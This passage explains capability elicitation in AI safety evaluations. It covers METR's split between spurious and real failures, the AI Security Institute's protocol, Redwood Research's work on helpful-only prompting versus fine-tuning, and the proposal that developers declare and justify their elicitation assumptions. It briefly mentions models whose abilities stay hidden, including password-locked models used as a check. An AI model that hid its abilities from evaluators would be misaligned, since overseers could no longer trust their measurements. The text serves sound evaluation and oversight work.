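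More is at stake in safety evaluations. If an evaluator wrongly decides that a model can't help with a cyberattack, the developer may release it without safeguards, and someone else may find the prompt the evaluator missed. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to elicit an ability a model already has, whereas teaching it a new one takes more information. Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have sometimes elicited hidden abilities long after a model's release.

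The underestimate can be large. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. An evaluator who skips elicitation may therefore report the abilities of a much smaller model.

The opposite mistake also causes problems in safety work. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* warns that its method can overestimate a model's abilities if evaluators wrongly treat real failures as easy to fix. A developer might then restrict a harmless model. Still, developers can reverse an unnecessary restriction later, unlike a public release of a model's weights.

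### How much elicitation a claim of inability requires

METR (2024), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published guidelines meant to predict what moderate further effort could achieve without requiring the evaluator to do all of it. Under these guidelines, evaluators should at least fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and let it reason step by step and run commands on a computer. They then improve the set-up on practice tasks and measure the result on separate test tasks.

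The guidelines sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them. A spurious failure, such as refusing, giving up early or getting the format wrong, has a simple fix that works across tasks. Evaluators should repair these failures even during the final test, or count the attempt as a success. A real failure, such as misunderstanding a technical concept, has no obvious fix. It counts against the model if evaluators have tried in good faith to fix such failures on the practice tasks. A trade-off has an easy fix that may do harm elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of time on long tasks, for example, but telling it to check less could cause errors on other tasks. Evaluators may repair a trade-off during the final test, or try to fix it on the practice tasks and count any failures that remain as real.

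METR also says evaluators can stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure in practice, and then with either all the other major types of failure or the five most important causes, if new types keep appearing after those five are dealt with. The evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so.

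Evaluators using this procedure could mistake a default to typical work for a real failure. One of METR's signs that a failure is spurious is that an attentive person without special knowledge can spot and correct it. Such a person would notice a refusal, but might not notice that a working program has a mediocre design or that a research plan is conventional. METR describes its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and had not confirmed by experiment that failures divide into spurious and real ones.

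Time limits can also leave the diagnosis uncertain. METR had about ten days to test OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, which was not enough to deal with all the spurious failures. It could not confidently set an upper limit on the models' abilities, partly because small changes to the surrounding software had already improved the results substantially.

The AI Security Institute's checklist for its own experiments covers choosing a baseline, running a pilot, keeping training and test data apart, fixing glaring failures and exhausting the prompting methods that might help. Its researchers also report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. The institute uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A claim that an amateur can't get dangerous help from a model may need only a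 wide search of prompts, but the same claim about a well-funded group that has stolen the weights should also hold after the model is fine-tuned.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two common methods of eliciting capabilities. One is to prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, which developers have not trained to refuse and can reuse to test many abilities. The other is to fine-tune a model for the dangerous task being tested. Prompting is more convenient, but Greenblatt and colleagues found that simple prompts often fail to reveal everything a model can do.

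Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their safety evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. They believe many of these assumptions can't yet be justified well. A developer who claims that a model lacks an ability can at least make the claim specific enough to check. In the system card, the report many developers publish with a new model, the developer could state who tried to elicit the ability, for how long, with what access and by which methods. The developer could also report whether the same team, using the same methods, recovered a known ability from a password-locked model, a check METR suggests. If the team did not, its failure on the new model is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.
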